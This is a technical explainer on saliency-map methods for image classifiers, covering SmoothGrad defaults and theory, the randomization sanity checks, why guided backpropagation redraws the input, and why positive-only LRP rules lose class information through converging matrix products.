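MONAI, a library for medical imaging, adds up the squared gradients by default, takes the square root of the sum and divides by the number of samples, n. For S = 5x, this gives 1 with 25 samples and 0.5 with 100, although the slope is always 5. Rescaling the heatmap hides the dependence on n but does not bring back the signs. A user has to switch off the "magnitude" setting to get the signed average. The *Saliency Library* from PAIR, a group at Google, also has a "magnitude" setting that is on by default and is not explained in its introductory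 guide.

The noise settings differ too. MONAI and PAIR use a standard deviation of 15% of the pixel range and 25 samples, close to the original recommendation. Captum uses 5 samples and a standard deviation of 1.0 in the units of the input, which equals the whole range if pixels run from 0 to 1 but is barely noticeable if they run from 0 to 255. For VarGrad, DEEL's library Xplique uses 50 samples and a standard deviation of 0.2. A paper that reports using SmoothGrad with default settings therefore needs to name the library.

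### Higher-order derivatives

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, used a Taylor expansion to find out what these averages contain. For a smooth function and many samples, SmoothGrad's value for pixel i begins with

∂S/∂x_i + (σ²/2) Σ_j ∂³S/∂x_i∂x_j² + …

The later terms contain higher derivatives and higher powers of σ. Seo and colleagues found no separate term for smoothing in this series and concluded that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth.

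That conclusion is mistaken, because the series as a whole is the smoothing. If the gradient is cos(mx), the series is

cos(mx) · (1 − m²σ²/2 + m⁴σ⁴/8 − …) = cos(mx) · exp(−m²σ²/2).

The higher-order terms add up to a factor that shrinks rapid oscillations and leaves slow ones almost unchanged, as a Gaussian blur should.

Seo and colleagues' result for VarGrad is more useful. The formula's leading term is σ² Σ_j (∂²S/∂x_i∂x_j)², and no term contains the gradient itself, which agrees with VarGrad being 0 for a linear model. Since VarGrad maps still looked good, they cautiously conjectured that higher-order derivatives are related to sensible explanations. They could not test the formulas directly because computing so many derivatives is impractical.

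Like the Taylor frameworks of Deng and colleagues, the expansion does not hold exactly for ReLU networks. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, it predicts 0 instead of 0.16. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are only piecewise smooth and argue that smooth functions can approximate them closely. But a close approximation must bend sharply near each kink, so its higher derivatives are very large there and the first few terms can give a poor estimate.

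### The same map without gradients

SmoothGrad turns out to give the same answer as a method that never computes a gradient. LIME explains a prediction by altering the input many times, recording the outputs and fitting a simple model to them. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a version for continuous inputs, C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise and fits a linear model by least squares. They prove that with unlimited samples, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both give pixel i the value

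cov(a_i, S(a)) / σ²,

where a is the noisy input. SmoothGrad's 0.16 for min(x, 1) is therefore also the slope of the best straight line through the function's outputs around x = 2. The proof does not cover ordinary LIME, which simplifies the features, weights the altered inputs by their distance from the original and prefers models with few features.

The formula resembles the Haufe transformation, but that method uses covariances from real data, in which a disturbance can affect several inputs together. SmoothGrad adds independent noise to each input. For the two sensors and the model x₁ − x₂, it returns the weights (1, −1) unchanged, so it still highlights the sensor that records only the disturbance.

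Agarwal and colleagues also prove that SmoothGrad maps change gradually from one input to the next. Their bound on the rate of change is the network's largest gradient divided by 2σ, so doubling the noise width σ halves the bound. The dependence on σ is right, but the constant seems to be too small by a factor of two when gradients change sign. For the function |x|, whose slope is −1 or 1, the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ near zero, which exceeds the bound of 0.5/σ. Stability alone is weak evidence that a map is useful, since a very wide blur gives a stable map that ignores the image.

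Their bound on the number of samples SmoothGrad needs quadruples when the desired error is halved. It grows only logarithmically with the number of pixels, while the bound for C-LIME grows slightly faster than linearly. In experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than their bounds, and SmoothGrad needed fewer than C-LIME. SmoothGrad is therefore the better choice when gradients are available, while C-LIME is an option when a user can see only the network's outputs.

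### Averaging relevance maps

One can average any kind of saliency map over noisy copies of the input. Smilkov and colleagues averaged integrated gradients and guided backpropagation maps this way and found that both became cleaner. SmoothLRP does the same with layer-wise relevance propagation, but its average is generally not the gradient of a smoothed function, because a relevance map is not a gradient.

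In the small network, the basic rule equals gradient times input, and averaging it over noisy copies with σ = 1 gives (4.45, −2.26) for class A. Multiplying the SmoothGrad map by the original input gives (3.16, −3.54) instead. The two differ because the basic rule multiplies each copy's gradient by that copy's own noisy pixels. Conservation still holds within each copy, where relevance sums to that copy's logit, so the averaged map sums to the smoothed logit, 2.19, rather than the original logit of 1.

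Binder and colleagues studied how quickly such averages converge. For both LRP and gradients, the error falls in proportion to 1/√m when averaging over m noisy copies of the input, but the constant factor depends on the method. Their bound for gradients grows with the size of the network's weights, while their bound for LRP's alpha-beta rule does not.

They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by averaging maps over two separate sets of noisy copies and measuring the distance between the two averages. For ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise and 25 copies per set, the median distance for squared gradients was 447 times as large as for the positive-only rule. Most of this difference comes from scale, since maps with smaller numbers have smaller distances between them. Rescaling every averaged map to the same overall size reduced the ratio to 2.2. With α = 2 and β = 1, rescaling reduced the ratio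 from 69 to about 1.

Rescaled maps from the positive-only rule settled faster than gradient maps in all three networks that Binder and colleagues tested. The gamma rule usually did so in the two convolutional networks, but it settled more slowly than the gradient in Swin-V2-Tiny, a vision transformer. Faster settling saves computation because fewer copies are enough. It is not evidence of faithfulness, since a map that ignored the input would need only one copy. Binder and colleagues explicitly make no claim about which method is better overall.

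## 2018: random weights expose guided backpropagation

If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned weights of several classifiers with random numbers and comparing the maps before and after. Guided backpropagation's maps changed too little. The same year, Nie and colleagues showed, mainly by proof, that when a network has random weights from the start, guided backpropagation produces roughly the input image, whichever class is chosen.

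### Erasing the weights or the labels

The parameter randomization test keeps the photograph and the architecture and changes only the weights. Adebayo and colleagues ran it in two ways. In cascading randomization, they gave the top layer random weights, then the top two layers, and so on down until every layer was random, which shows how quickly a map loses its resemblance to the original. In independent randomization, they randomized a single layer and kept the trained weights in all the others, which shows which layers the map depends on.

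For photographs, they used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with a top-5 accuracy of 93.9%, and randomized it in 17 stages. They also used two types of small network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. The first had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, and reached 99.2% accuracy on MNIST. The second had only fully connected layers and reached 98.7%. They drew the random weights from a normal distribution with the extreme values removed, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

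In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the data instead. They shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label "2", and trained a network until it classified more than 95% of these images as labelled. The network can only do this by memorizing the images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images. They argue that if a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not have explained anything about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

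Adebayo and colleagues call these tests sanity checks rather than a verdict on existing methods. A map that changes when the network changes can still be wrong. Every method also produces maps that stay the same under some changes to the network, which is a problem only if the task depends on what changed. Debugging a network requires a map that depends on its weights. A map that doesn't depend on the weights could still reveal something about the architecture, since even untrained convolutional networks can remove noise from images or fill in missing parts.

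### Results by method

Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar two maps were in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the absolute values, which compares the order of the pixels from faintest to brightest
- the rank correlation of the signed values, from most negative to most positive
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, here 5 by 5 pixels
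- the correlation between histograms that record the directions of edges in the two maps

To find out what score indicates no similarity, they compared pure noise with the gradient maps of 50 photographs. The average score on each of the four measures was within 0.002 of zero.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map becomes more disconnected |
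| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Map looks similar, but the signs change | Map looks similar, but the signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Reported as unchanged | Map changes, but still covers most of the digit |

SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially with shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test along with guided backpropagation, which supplies its fine detail. Randomizing one layer at a time gave results consistent with cascading randomization, and the maps of both guided methods stayed almost the same whichever layer was randomized.

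Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues count it among the methods that pass, but on Inception v3 its SSIM scores were about as high as those of the two guided methods. Its scores may be high partly because any window that is blank in both maps gets a perfect SSIM score, and Grad-CAM's maps often have large blank areas. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) criticize the tests more broadly, arguing that the choice of classification tasks confounds the results.

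### How the input gets onto the map

The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients look contradictory. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible after the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute values remained high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

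The reason is that both methods multiply by the input. Take a row of six pixels that crosses a white pen stroke on a black background:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0.3 | −2 |
| Gradient, random weights | −1 | 0.4 | −1.5 | 2 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
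| Gradient times input, random weights | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The two gradients are unrelated. But after multiplication by the input, both maps are zero on the background and nonzero on the stroke, so heatmaps of their absolute values show the same stroke, and the change in the network is visible only in the signs.

The effect on the rank correlation can be large. Suppose that a fifth of an image's pixels are strokes with the value 1, the rest are background with the value 0, and the two gradients are independent. In both maps, the background pixels share the lowest rank and the stroke pixels rank above them, so the rank correlation of the absolute values is about 0.98. If the signs are kept, the background ranks in the middle and each stroke pixel falls randomly above or below it, so the expected correlation is 0. The correlation of 0.98 therefore comes from the image that both maps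 share.

Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying a fixed image by random vectors instead of gradients. The image dominated the result, especially when many of its pixels were zero. DeepLIFT and the epsilon rule of layer-wise relevance propagation have the same problem wherever they approximate gradient times input. With a baseline other than zero, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT multiply by the difference between image and baseline, so the map shows that difference.

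These methods do depend on the weights, most visibly in the sign of the map's values. A two-colour map shows the sign, which a heatmap of absolute values discards. Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone judging by eye could easily mistake the maps of a network trained on random labels for legitimate explanations.

### A bug, and what survives it

Adebayo and colleagues originally reported that guided backpropagation maps do not change, no matter how much of the network one randomizes. When Sixt and colleagues repeated the test in 2020, they obtained different maps. A footnote in their paper confirms that a bug in the original code had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical for early layers (those closest to the input).

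The claim that nothing in the network matters is therefore too strong. But when Sixt and colleagues randomized the network's last layer in the repeated test, the guided backpropagation maps stayed identical. This narrower result is enough to rule the method out as an explanation of a classification. The last layer combines the same features into one score for "gazelle" and another for "boat", so a map that doesn't depend on that layer can't explain why one score is higher.

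The bug may also have affected one of the most striking examples in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps". The example compares two guided backpropagation maps for an X-ray image, one from a network trained to estimate children's ages from their bones and the other from the same network with completely random weights. The maps are virtually indistinguishable, but randomizing all the weights also randomizes the early layers, where the bug was active.

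### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by a different method, a proof about a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. Every weight is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. If y is one patch of the image and w_i is the weights of filter i, the filter's unit at that patch is active when w_i · y is positive. The unit contributes to the chosen logit with the weight V_i.

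1. On the backward pass, the unit of filter i receives the signal V_i. If the unit is active, it adds V_i w_i to the patch. The plain gradient at the patch is the sum of these terms over all active filters.

2. In the plain gradient, V_i is as often positive as negative, so the terms tend to cancel and the map looks like noise. Guided backpropagation applies a ReLU to the backward signal and so keeps only the positive V_i. Their average, counting the blocked ones as zero, is c/√(2π), or about 0.4c. The terms now add up instead of cancelling.

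3. The filters that remain are those with a positive response to y, and their average points in the direction of y. To see why, take the patch y = (3, 4) and the filter (2, 1), which responds to it. The mirror image of this filter across the line through y is (0.4, 2.2), which is exactly as likely to occur and responds equally strongly. The average of the two is (1.2, 1.6), a multiple of (3, 4). Every other filter also has such a mirror image, so everything that does not point along y averages out.

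4. The top weights and the filters are independent, so one can multiply their averages. With N filters, the patch receives approximately

N · c²/(2π) · y/‖y‖,

where ‖y‖ is the length of y as a vector. This is a small copy of the patch itself. Adding up the copies for all the overlapping patches gives back the image.

The result does not depend on the chosen class. With enough filters, every logit therefore has the same map, which shows the input even though the network is untrained.

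The recovery is approximate. Each copy is divided by the length of its patch, so a faint patch comes back as strongly as a bright one. Nie and colleagues ignore the borders of the image and assume that all patches have the same length. Without that assumption, the map is still the image, but with its local contrast evened out.

### Small filters and max-pooling

The averages in the proof become reliable only with many filters. The small network has just three hidden units, and guided backpropagation for class A at the input (2, 1) gives (4, −4), which does not resemble the input.

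Nie and colleagues cite a bound under which the number of filters needed grows in proportion to the number of weights per filter. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and they estimate that about a thousand such filters reduce the error to below 0.1. A fully connected unit that receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 weights, so the same bound requires about 5,600 times as many units. The clear pictures therefore have two causes, small filters and the backward ReLU.

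Experiments with random weights were consistent with this. On a photograph of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat in a convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, but noise in a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Nie and colleagues then shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels so that they could try far more hidden units. Even with 70,000, the fully connected network produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with only 64 filters.

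A deconvnet also keeps only positive backward signals, but it has no forward mask. Its average therefore includes filters that did not respond to the patch, and the average of all random filters is zero. So the deconvnet produced noise in the random network without pooling, as the plain gradient did.

Max-pooling largely restores the selection of active units that a deconvnet loses by ignoring the forward ReLU mask. Silent units output 0, so the largest value in a pooling patch usually belongs to an active unit, and the switches send the backward signal to that unit. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to the random network, the deconvnet picture changed from noise to a recognizable cat. This fits the earlier finding by Springenberg and colleagues that deconvnets fail without switches.

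However, pooling selects active units imperfectly, because it discards an active unit if another in the same patch is stronger and selects an inactive one if none is active. Adding filters therefore cannot make a deconvnet's copy perfect. Nie and colleagues think this may explain the texture-like patterns in its pictures.

The argument also applies to deeper random networks, where the signals that reach the first layer from later layers still behave approximately like independent random numbers with mean 0. In VGG-16 with random weights, both guided backpropagation and the deconvnet reproduced the photograph in fine detail, while the gradient was noise.

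### From random weights to trained ones

Trained weights are not independent random numbers, so the proof does not apply to them. For the trained VGG-16, Nie and colleagues instead give two less rigorous arguments.

First, training restricts which patches the filters respond to. Many filters in the first layer detect edges, so a patch of clear sky may activate none of them and disappear from the map. Higher layers filter out more patches. The result is a partial copy of the image, which would explain why guided backpropagation maps of trained networks show the object's outlines on a clean background.

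The second argument is meant to explain why the class hardly matters. Nie and colleagues picked two units at random from the first fully connected layer and plotted the distribution of each one's weights. The two distributions were almost the same, so they inferred that all the units in the layer have almost the same map. Any positive mixture of these units, for any class, would then also give that map.

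The inference has a gap, because two units can have the same weight values in different places. In the small network, the first hidden unit has weights (1, −1) and the third has (−1, 1), so their weight distributions are identical but their maps are opposites. The inference is valid only if the weights are also arranged more or less at random, so that their differences average out over many inputs, and similar distributions alone do not establish this.

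Nie and colleagues also found more direct evidence in partly trained networks. They loaded the learned weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left all later layers random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, the guided backpropagation maps lost more of the background. After the first layer of the fifth and last convolutional block, loading the remaining layers, including the fully connected ones, made almost no difference.

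They then did the reverse, randomizing one layer of the trained network at a time. A random first layer made the map blurry. A random layer in the third block gave a clean map that included much of the background, and one in the fifth block gave a clean map without it. These comparisons are visual, but they are an independent randomization test with separate code. They agree with the corrected account that guided backpropagation depends on the early layers and depends little on the late ones.

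The results for ResNet-50 were similar, except for additional grid-like textures. Nie and colleagues suspect that the connections that skip layers cause these textures, but they did not analyse this.

### Two classes and a panda

Nie and colleagues compared maps for two classes on 10,000 photographs, using VGG-16 with both learned and random weights. In both versions, the two gradient maps differed much more than the two maps from the deconvnet or from guided backpropagation. With learned weights, the deconvnet's two maps differed slightly more on average than those of guided backpropagation, which produces cleaner pictures. Nie and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between visual quality and class sensitivity.

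A random network contains no information about classes, yet its gradient maps for two logits differ greatly because each logit has different random weights. A large distance between maps can therefore come from noise and is weak evidence that a method explains the class, though a small distance does rule out a useful explanation.

In another experiment, Nie and colleagues slightly changed the pixels of a panda photograph in the direction that most increased VGG-16's error. People would still see the same panda, but the network classified the image as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same.

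One would expect this from methods that mostly redraw the image, since the two images are nearly identical. The experiment gives weaker support to Nie and colleagues' other conclusion, that the gradient highlights the pixels important for the class. Smilkov and colleagues had found that a tiny amount of noise changes the gradient noticeably even when the classification stays the same, so the panda's gradient map might have changed even if the class had not. Separating the two effects would have required a control image with equally small random changes.

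### Why true gradients also show edges

Only the modified rules redraw the image, but even the unmodified chain rule can produce outlines that have nothing to do with learning. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that slides a single 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU, and sums the results over all positions.

The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active positions, so it depends only on which of the nine positions around the pixel are active. In a uniform region, these positions are all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some positions switch on or off, and the gradient changes.

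A one-dimensional version makes this easy to follow. Let the filter have the weights (3, −1, −1), so that its value at each position is three times the pixel on the left, minus the pixel itself and the pixel on the right. The image is a long strip that is dark on the left and bright on the right:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
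| Filter value | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Active? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 in both the dark and the bright region and differs from 1 only around the step. The filter weights here are arbitrary. With a random filter, the maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all resembled the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many convolutional layers, but they do not prove it.

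Adebayo and colleagues also compared the saliency maps of Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, a tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no trained network or training data, but its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. By SSIM, the closest were those from guided backpropagation and its variants, which also responded least to randomization. When they set everything except the edges of a photograph to zero, the guided backpropagation maps looked much the same.

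Objects have edges, so an edge detector will mark the features that a person considers relevant to the class. Someone who already knows the picture shows a bird can easily assume that the network relied on the outlined beak and wings. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias, and it helps explain why people had found guided backpropagation so convincing.

However, guided backpropagation does more than detect edges. Nie and colleagues compared it with a simple edge detector that subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left. The detector marked every horizontal change in brightness, whereas guided backpropagation in the trained VGG-16 left out some of the background because of the learned weights in the convolutional layers.

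## 2020: why many relevance rules ignore the last layers

Guided backpropagation reconstructs the image because it blocks negative signals at every ReLU. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) doesn't block these signals, but several of its rules also produce maps that hardly change with the class. In "When Explanations Lie", Sixt and colleagues compared two maps that the positive-only rule produced for VGG-16, one for "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel". After they rescaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the sum of the absolute differences between them was 0.000371. They traced this similarity to a property of matrix products that doesn't depend on which classes are compared.

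### A product of non-negative matrices

Under the positive-only rule, the backward step through a layer multiplies the relevance vector by a matrix. Each column gives the shares of one upper unit's relevance that go to the lower units. These shares are never negative, and they sum to 1. The whole backward pass applies the product of these matrices to a vector whose only nonzero entry is the chosen logit.

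*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) had already described the same rule as a random walk. A walker starts at the unit for a class and steps down to a lower unit with a probability equal to that unit's share. The relevance of a unit is the probability that the walker passes through it. In many random walks, the walker's position after enough steps depends very little on the starting point, which here is the unit for the class.

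Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take a sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, and suppose that the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The product of the matrices then approaches a rank-1 matrix, in which every column is a multiple of one vector c. Such a matrix can be written as C = cγᵀ, so for any starting vector v

Cv = (γᵀv) · c.

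The starting vector v affects only the number γᵀv, so the choice of class can change the scale or sign of the map, but not the pattern c.

The proof tracks the angles between the columns. Non-negative columns all lie in one corner of the space and span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces columns that are non-negative combinations of the old ones, so they lie inside the same cone. The cone therefore never widens, and under the stated conditions it narrows to a single direction.

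Two 2×2 matrices show how much signs can matter. The first is [[2, 1], [1, 2]], written row by row, and the second is [[1, −1], [1, 1]]. The cosine of the angle between two columns is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Power | Columns, non-negative matrix | Cosine | Columns, signed matrix | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.8 | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | 0 |
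| 2 | (5, 4) and (4, 5) | 0.976 | (0, 2) and (−2, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (14, 13) and (13, 14) | 0.997 | (−2, 2) and (−2, −2) | 0 |

With the first matrix, the gap between the cosine and 1 shrinks about ninefold with each multiplication. After ten multiplications, the columns are (29525, 29524) and (29524, 29525), which are too similar to tell apart in a heatmap. The second matrix rotates every vector by 45 degrees and lengthens it, so the columns of every power are at right angles.

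Matrices with negative entries can avoid this convergence, but they don't always. For the first three powers of [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], the cosines between the two columns are −0.8, −0.976 and −0.997. The columns approach opposite directions on the same line, so the product also approaches rank 1, and the starting vector again determines only the result's scale and sign.

The positive-only rule conserves relevance, so every column of the matrix product sums to 1. Once the columns point in the same direction, they are identical, and each class's map is the same pattern multiplied by that class's logit. Normalizing the maps removes the logit's magnitude, so they can differ only in sign.

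The theorem's conditions matter in convolutional networks. The identity matrix is non-negative, but its columns are at right angles and it leaves every vector unchanged. Similarly, 1 by 1 pixel filters never mix positions, so relevance converges separately at each position and the pattern across positions can still depend on the class. Larger filters overlap and mix neighbouring positions, so the whole map converges, though more slowly than in fully connected layers.

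The theorem describes infinitely many layers and does not establish how close a 16-layer network comes to the limit. Sixt and colleagues therefore multiplied random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. Non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, even when half of their entries were zero. After seven multiplications, the product's columns were identical up to rounding error. When they added negative entries with a weight β, the products still converged for β below about 4.

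### Measuring convergence in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues then tested real networks on 200 validation images. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. Their first two tests compared maps by structural similarity (SSIM):

- They explained the logit of the correct class and then a randomly chosen logit. The two maps should differ, because the network's weights give the two logits different meanings.
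- They repeated the cascading version of the parameter randomization test. Randomizing the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a map, so for the positive-only rule they also compared the original with the inverted map and kept the higher score.

The methods split into two groups. In the first, the maps for the correct and the random logit had an SSIM very close to 1, and they stayed almost the same even when convolutional layers had random weights. In the second, the SSIM between the two logits' maps was between 0.4 and 0.8, and the maps changed when the weights did.

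The third test measures convergence directly, without changing the weights. It replaces the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, propagates both down by the method's own rules and computes the cosine between them at each lower layer. If the product of matrices has rank 1, the two vectors end up on the same line. Sixt and colleagues call this measure cosine similarity convergence. They used five random vectors per image, or 1,000 paths in total. In convolutional layers they computed the cosine separately at each position, so the measure shows whether the mixture of channels at a position still depends on the layers above.

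| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | Does not converge |
| LRP, α = 1 and β = 0 (positive-only) | Converges, among the fastest |
| LRP, α = 2 and β = 1 | Converges |
| LRP, α = 5 and β = 4 | Converges considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| PatternAttribution | Converges more slowly, but still exponentially |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvnet | Hardly depend on later layers, for a different reason |
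| DeepLIFT | Does not converge |

The cosine reached at least 0.99 for the converging methods, except with α = 5 and β = 4 on VGG-16, where it was lower. Convergence does not require a deep network, since the median cosine for the positive-only rule was within one millionth of 1 even in the small six-layer CIFAR-10 network.

The basic rule avoids this convergence because it equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, and the gradient keeps the signs of all the weights. With α = 2 and β = 1, the matrices contain negative entries, but evidently too few or too weak to prevent convergence. Raising the values to 5 and 4 weakened the convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier. So within the alpha-beta family, the clean maps came from the settings that lose the most information about the class. Convergence may also partly explain why Montavon and colleagues found the positive-only rule more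 stable on GoogleNet.

PatternAttribution needs a separate argument because its matrices can have negative entries. It multiplies each of a unit's weights by the corresponding entry of a direction learned from the data. This direction is the covariance matrix of the unit's inputs multiplied by the unit's weight vector. Multiplying any vector by a covariance matrix turns it towards the direction in which the data vary most, so the learned directions of different units resemble one another. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that the matrix products must converge, and their evidence comes from a single set of learned directions for VGG-16.

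Guided backpropagation and deconvnets fail in another way. Their backward ReLU depends on the backward signal, so the backward pass is not multiplication by a fixed product of matrices and the theorem does not apply. Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues' analysis of these methods.

### Why DeepLIFT escapes

In layers that compute weighted sums, DeepLIFT uses the network's own weights, including the negative ones. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, and a negative weight turns one kind into the other. A unit can therefore receive a positive contribution by lowering another unit that would have lowered the score.

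Sixt and colleagues tested whether this mixing is what prevents convergence. They built a version of DeepLIFT in which positive contributions pass only through positive weights and negative contributions only through negative weights, so the two are computed separately. The positive contributions are then computed with a product of non-negative matrices. In effect, so are the negative ones, because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries. As the theory predicted, this version converged about as fast as the positive-only rule, although rounding problems spoiled the measurement in the first layers of ResNet-50.

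The signed matrix from the table behaves the same way. If we replace its −1 with 0, it becomes [[1, 0], [1, 1]]. The cosine between its columns, which was always 0 before, is now 0.707 for the matrix itself, 0.894 for its square and 0.949 for its cube.

This experiment is good evidence for the explanation because it changes only one part of the method. It does not show that DeepLIFT's maps are right, since a method can depend on every layer and still produce a misleading map, for example because of a badly chosen baseline. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM also avoid the convergence problem, but that does not show that their maps are right either.

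Sixt and colleagues also discuss why so few people had noticed the problem. If a map looks unreasonable, people can easily blame the network, since nobody knows what the correct map would be. Most pictures in the usual data sets contain objects of only one class, which hides the problem. The early layers may also be enough in some applications. In brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, local features predict the disease and the whole brain is affected, so there is little conflicting evidence for a map to separate.

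### Composite rules

Composite LRP, which uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones, did better in VGG-16. The relevance did not converge in the three fully connected layers, and the maps changed when Sixt and colleagues randomized the weights. But the relevance began to converge as soon as the alpha-beta rule was applied, so the choice of class can rescale regions of such a map but not change the detail within them.

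The composite rule did not prevent global convergence in ResNet-50. This network has only one fully connected layer, and the average pooling layer before it passes the same vector back to every position of the last feature maps. These maps are only 7 by 7, so a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to mix relevance across the entire map.

Composite rules have also done badly where researchers knew which region should be relevant. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) tested four variants on networks that predict properties of a particular brain structure, such as the volume of the hippocampus. On this task, the variants' false positive rates, which reflect relevance outside the correct region, ranged from 0.41 to 0.72, compared with 0.00 for SmoothGrad. This failure differs from class-insensitivity, because the test does not require separating two classes in one image. But it shows that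 the composite rule's partial success on VGG-16 does not guarantee that it will work elsewhere.

### Subtracting a second map

Researchers noticed that the positive-only rule hardly depends on the class before anyone explained why. Zhang and colleagues found that their map for "elephant" also highlighted a zebra in the same photograph. They added an imaginary "non-elephant" unit, whose weights are those of the elephant unit with the signs reversed, then subtracted its map from the elephant's and kept only the positive part. Because the backward walk is linear, the method can subtract the two signals just below the output and send the difference down in a single pass.

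The effect was large in what Zhang and colleagues call the pointing game, where a map succeeds if its brightest point lies on an object of the chosen class. On photographs from PASCAL VOC in which the object was small and another kind of object was present, their results with GoogleNet were:

| Map | Success |
|---|---|
| Always the centre of the image | 42.6% |
| Deconvnet | 49.4% |
| LRP | 50.2% |
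| Excitation backpropagation | 60.4% |
| Gradient | 61.4% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 72.3% |

Contrast did not help with every task. When Zhang and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the error rose from 38.7% without contrast to 57.0% with it. The contrastive map usually covers only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to point to the object but not to draw a box around it.

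Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied the idea to LRP in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. Using AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, they first computed maps for each photograph's top three classes and for ten other classes together. Maps of the same photograph were almost identical. They attributed this to the ReLU masks and pooling switches, because the same units receive relevance whichever class is being explained.

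Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation. The plain gradient is good evidence against it, because it passes through the same masks and switches but its values differ much more between classes. Masks and switches determine which units can receive a signal, not how much each one receives. The positive-only rule loses information about the class because the amounts it assigns for different classes become proportional to one another.

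Contrastive LRP subtracts a second map from the ordinary LRP map, starting both with the same total relevance. One version spreads the second map's starting relevance evenly over all the other classes, and the other reverses the signs of the last layer's weights, as Zhang and colleagues did. In photographs of zebras and elephants, ordinary LRP highlighted both animals whichever class it was explaining, but both contrastive versions highlighted only the animal that matched the class. Gu and colleagues report that the contrastive maps always distinguished the classes but did not always make sense, and that similar classes still had similar maps.

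They also replaced a 9-by-9-pixel patch around the brightest point of each map and recorded how far the activation for the correct class fell. On VGG16, the average drop was 0.371 for LRP, 0.384 and 0.391 for the two contrastive versions, and 0.448 for guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation therefore came first, even though it barely depends on the class. Most of these photographs contain one main object, so the test measures whether a map finds an important spot but gives little evidence about whether it distinguishes between classes.

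The non-negative matrix helps explain why subtraction works. Dividing it by 3 makes its columns sum to 1. After three layers, the scaled matrix turns the opposite starting vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into the similar maps (14/27, 13/27) and (13/27, 14/27). Subtracting the other class's map leaves (1/27, −1/27) for one class and (−1/27, 1/27) for the other, which normalization scales up to full brightness. Subtraction can therefore recover only the class differences that remain after the backward pass. After ten layers, the difference is only 1/59,049 of the total, and with enough layers it disappears in rounding error.

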